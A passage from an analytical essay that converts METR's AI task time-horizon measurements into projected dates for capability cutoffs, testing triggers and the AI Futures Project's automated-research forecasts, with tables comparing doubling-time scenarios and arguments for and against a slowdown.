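Here *u* is the factor by which the true horizon could exceed the estimate, *d* is the number of days until the next test takes effect, including any head start of unreleased models, and *D* is the doubling time in days. With METR's historical factor of two for *u*, 60 days for unreleased models plus four months between tests for *d*, and the latest doubling time of 110 days for *D*, the divisor is about 6.2, and the trigger for a 20-hour line is 3 hours 13 minutes. METR's projection implies a similar margin, since its bound was five times the measured horizon before the widening and 7.4 times after.

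A margin that large will cause false alarms, but developers can shrink it. Using about 420 tasks near the line would cut *u* to 1.25 and raise the trigger to about 5 hours. Testing the best internal model every month would raise it to more than 8 hours, even with *u* still at 2. More frequent testing therefore helps more than adding several hundred tasks, and probably costs far less, provided that evaluators have access to the models before release.

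For a line at a working month, or 167 hours, the same arithmetic gives a trigger of 27 hours with a test every four months and a 60-day head start. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours already exceed that. With monthly tests of internal models, the trigger is 69 hours, which GPT-6 Astra has not reached.

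## Turning a cutoff into a date

A cutoff implies a date once someone supplies a starting point and a growth rate. If the horizons of the best models keep doubling at a steady pace,

waiting time = *D* × log₂( *L* × *r* / *h* )

where *D* is the doubling time, *L* is the task length in the cutoff and *h* is the current 50% horizon. The rate factor *r* is the ratio of the 50% horizon to the horizon at the success rate in the cutoff. The bracket gives the factor by which the 50% horizon still has to grow, and the logarithm turns that into a number of doublings.

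An agent meets the cutoff "a month at 80%" if it succeeds at 80% of 167-hour tasks. If its 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, its 50% horizon is 835 hours. That is 21 times GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, or 4.4 doublings. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports from METR's November update, those doublings would take about 16 months.

The table does the same for other cutoffs, counting from the update on 20 November 2026. The last column uses the older doubling time of seven months. In January, METR recalculated the 2019 to 2025 trend using the newer suite's estimates for recent models and again got 196 days, which it reports as seven months.

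| Cutoff | Rate factor | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at that pace | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month at 50% | 1 | 2.1 | 7 months | July 2027 | 14 months |
| Month at 80% | 5 | 4.4 | 16 months | March 2028 | 31 months |
| Month at 99% | 69 to 207 | 8.2 to 9.8 | 29 to 35 months | May to October 2029 | 57 to 68 months |
| Year (2,000 hours) at 50% | 1 | 5.6 | 20 months | July 2028 | 40 months |
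| Year at 80% | 5 | 8.0 | 29 months | April 2029 | 56 months |
| Year at 99% | 69 to 207 | 11.8 to 13.3 | 42 to 48 months | May to November 2030 | 82 to 93 months |
| Month at 50%, real operations at a thirtieth of the test horizon | 30 | 7.0 | 25 months | December 2028 | 49 months |
| Year at 50%, real operations at a thirtieth | 30 | 10.6 | 38 months | January 2030 | 74 months |

At 99% success, the shorter wait assumes a constant risk of failure and the longer one assumes METR's logistic curve. The factor of 30 is close to the gap at 80% success between METR's tests and the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give their agents. At 50% success the gap was only a factor of 18, so the last two rows are somewhat pessimistic about research. Those rows don't apply to network intrusion.

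These dates are for public models. METR has allowed 60 days for the time a developer uses a model before releasing it, so a company's internal models could reach each cutoff about two months earlier.

### What a disagreement costs in time

On an exponential trend, making the requirement harder by a fixed factor adds a fixed delay, equal to the doubling time *D* times the base-2 logarithm of the factor. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about 8 months, whether the task takes a month or a year. Requiring 99% instead of 50% adds 22 to 28 months, and increasing the task length from a month to a year adds 13 months.

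Someone who worries about "a month at 50%" and someone who worries about "a year at 99%" therefore expect the danger to arrive 35 to 41 months apart. That gap would be 68 to 79 months if horizons doubled every seven months, and 19 to 23 months if they doubled every two. Faster growth brings the dates closer together, so the choice of cutoff matters less, but it also leaves everyone less time to prepare.

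Measurement errors in the horizon work the same way. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error in the human times could put every horizon off by a factor of 2.3, which would move every date in the table by 4.3 months at the faster pace. That is more than half the wait for a one-month horizon at 50% success, but a tenth of the wait for a one-year horizon at 99%.

An error in the doubling time shifts distant dates more than near ones, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 had a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Across that range, the wait for month-long tasks at a 50% success rate is 7 to 11 months. The wait for year-long tasks at 99% is 41 to 62 months, even with the constant-hazard conversion.

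Another way to account for real conditions is to start from OpenAI's internal success rates instead of dividing METR's horizon by 30. Those rates imply a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and a doubling time of 5.0 months. The 50% horizon would then reach a month in about May 2029 and a year in late 2030. The share of impossible tasks is unknown. If it were 30%, the starting horizon would be 5 hours 39 minutes, the doubling time would be 3.6 months, and the horizon would reach a month in spring 2028, more than a year earlier.

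### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

The table assumes a constant doubling time. Growth is superexponential if the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Suppose the next doubling takes *D* and each one after that is shorter by a fraction *s*. Then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ) / *s*

and however large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds *D*/*s*. With *D* at 3.6 months and *s* at 10%, horizons pass every finite length within 36 months. The next table compares this with a constant doubling time and with the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before.

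| Cutoff | Each doubling 10% slower | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month at 50% | 8 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Month at 80% | 19 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| Year at 50% | 26 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| Year at 80% | 41 months | 29 months | 20 months |
| Year at 99% | 74 to 92 months | 42 to 48 months | 26 to 27 months |
| Any length at all | never | never | 36 months |

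The shape of the growth curve hardly affects the projected date for one-month tasks at a 50% success rate, because that cutoff is only two doublings away. For one-year tasks at 99%, the projected wait ranges from about two years to more than six, depending on the curve. Under superexponential growth, the two rules for converting to 99% give dates only about a month apart.

Past data can't settle which column is right. METR tried several curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling time has shortened since then, but that could be a one-time change around 2024 rather than a continuing trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. If each doubling took 10% less time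 than the last, the doubling time would have fallen by about a quarter over the three doublings between January and November 2026. METR's estimates average over several years of models and depend on the task suite, so they could easily miss a change of that size.

The main argument for superexponential growth is that a plain exponential never reaches the infinite horizon of an AI that can do everything people can do. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* calls it plausible that the horizon will become infinite at a finite date, because the success curves of newer models have been getting flatter. It still favors extrapolating the horizon itself, since the slopes of individual curves are very noisy.

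Cotra suggested in March that longer software projects are easier to split among a team, so few year-long tasks may be more than a collection of shorter ones. If the most extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces.

If "consistently" means 80% of the time, the exponential trend reaches 80 hours in November 2027, about a year and a half before it reaches a year at 80%. Cotra doubted that the extreme form would hold, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. The trend reaches two months at 80% in mid-2028. Either way, an agent would pass the long cutoffs earlier than in the first table, because it could do so without learning to do any single piece of work that takes a year.

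### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed attempt to turn horizons into dates. Its target for coding is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasting model uses effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, so a method that halves the computing power needed counts as a doubling of effective compute. One setting determines how much more or less effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes than the previous one. Changing this setting alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

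The group's forecasts have moved substantially in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had shortened its assumed doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. If the doubling time stays constant, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by six or seven months.

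By August the group no longer relied mainly on horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, they assumed that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

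The waiting-time formula also works for uplift. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the amount above 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With an uplift of 4, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey in April, and the other inputs unchanged, the date becomes September 2027. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound, it becomes spring 2030. This method doesn't require choosing a task length, but it needs a reliable estimate of present uplift, and the available estimates differ widely.

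The three forecasters weighted the methods differently and added their own judgement:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible. Their early dates are within six months of each other, but their late dates span four decades.

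Less than three months later, in November, the group moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This is a higher bar than the Automated Coder. It means that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

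The largest single cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From its twofold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then tried several ways of projecting it forward:

| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
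|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Projection of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential projection of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

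The agreement among these dates is weaker support than it looks, because the methods rely on some of the same evidence about Anthropic. The earliest date comes from the few simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and it moves later when the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. With the same 80% share, the speed-up from AI would then be about 1.2 today. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking which is right. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors in the modelling, and hadn't worked out why their earlier model had failed.

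If the longest 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 70 hours in late February 2027 and 530 hours at the end of the year. Under their forecast, fully automated research would therefore arrive before the horizon reached a year, and perhaps before it reached a month. If the forecast is right, either a one-year cutoff is too long to warn of this danger or horizons are about to grow much faster than they have so far.

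### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2025 paper that introduced the measure forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon between 2027 and 2031, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025, the long-run doubling time of 207 days puts that date at about May 2029. The present trend puts it at July 2027, early in the range.

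By the same calculation, the old trend would have put the best horizon at about 8 hours by late November 2026, but the reported figure was 40 hours. Going from 59 minutes to 40 hours in 21 months means one doubling every 3.9 months, though some of the increase may come from METR changing its task suite twice in that time.

Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 is more useful for judging present-day forecasts, because Cotra revised it seven weeks later. Claude Opus 4.6 had already succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR rated above eight hours, so Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

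November's 40 hours is between the two forecasts. On a trend through that figure, the best horizon passed 24 hours around the start of September, about four months earlier than the January median implied, and will pass 100 hours in April 2027, three or four months later than the March guess. These misses are small given error bars of a factor of two. They look larger in hours because the horizon doubles in less than four months.

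Others have expected faster growth than occurred. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at an argument that greatly expanded training might bring an eight-hour horizon by that month. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but without the large jumps the argument allowed for. The best models passed eight hours about half a year later, between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February.

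Progress has also been slower than the scenario "AI 2027" predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative predictions was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. A later update using data to July raised the figure to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, and at 65% of the pace this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Yet the same group calculated in November that AI's contribution to research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. If both comparisons are right, AI began speeding up research at a lower level of measured ability than the scenario assumed.

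A similar mismatch appears in *METR Time Horizons*. Early in 2026, it estimated that a six-month horizon would probably be enough for AI companies to speed up their research about twofold, and that models might reach that horizon in early 2028. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup reached roughly twofold in October 2026, when the longest published horizon was about a working week. Six working months is 25 times as long, a gap that would take almost 17 months to close on the current trend. Anthropic may have had better models internally, and the twofold figure is uncertain, but this kind of error is larger than any of the errors in forecasting horizons. Forecasters predicted fairly well when models would reach a given horizon, but were worse at predicting what would happen when they did.

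### The case that growth will slow

The same essay predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It attributed much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budgets. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the budget, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%, and making it a hundred times larger roughly doubles the total. The next tenfold increase would bring the total to about eleven times the original. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

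Budgets are limited too, and the essay notes that continuing to expand computing power at the recent pace would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, before counting any help from AI. The essay also mentions Toby Ord's suggestion that recent gains may have come mainly from letting models use more computing power on each task. That source of progress would also run out.

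However, AI progressed quickly in 2024 and 2025 without computing power growing faster than before, which suggests that ability depends less on computing power than people had believed. AI could also take over the search for better training methods as other sources of progress run out. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding no strong diminishing returns so far.

For a while, growth in the 80% horizon seemed to have slowed. A commenter on the essay thought it had returned to the older, slower trend after OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 80% horizon rose from 32 to 70 minutes, doubling about every five months, while the 50% horizon doubled every three and a half. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. Then Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about three hours in March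 tests, which made the 80% trend since GPT-5 at least as fast as the 50% trend.

The November update shows no slowdown either, so nearly half of the period in which the essay expected one has passed without it. A slowdown could still come in 2027. METR explains that the first part of an S-shaped growth curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off.

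A slowdown also wouldn't undo the faster growth that came before it. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times longer than after two years of doubling every seven months. If growth then slowed to the seven-month pace, the trend would stay about two years ahead. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months for another year and every seven months after that, a one-month horizon at 50% success still arrives in July 2027. A one-month horizon at 80% takes 19 months instead of 16, a one-year horizon at 50% takes 28 instead of 20, and a one-year horizon at 80% takes 44 instead of 29.
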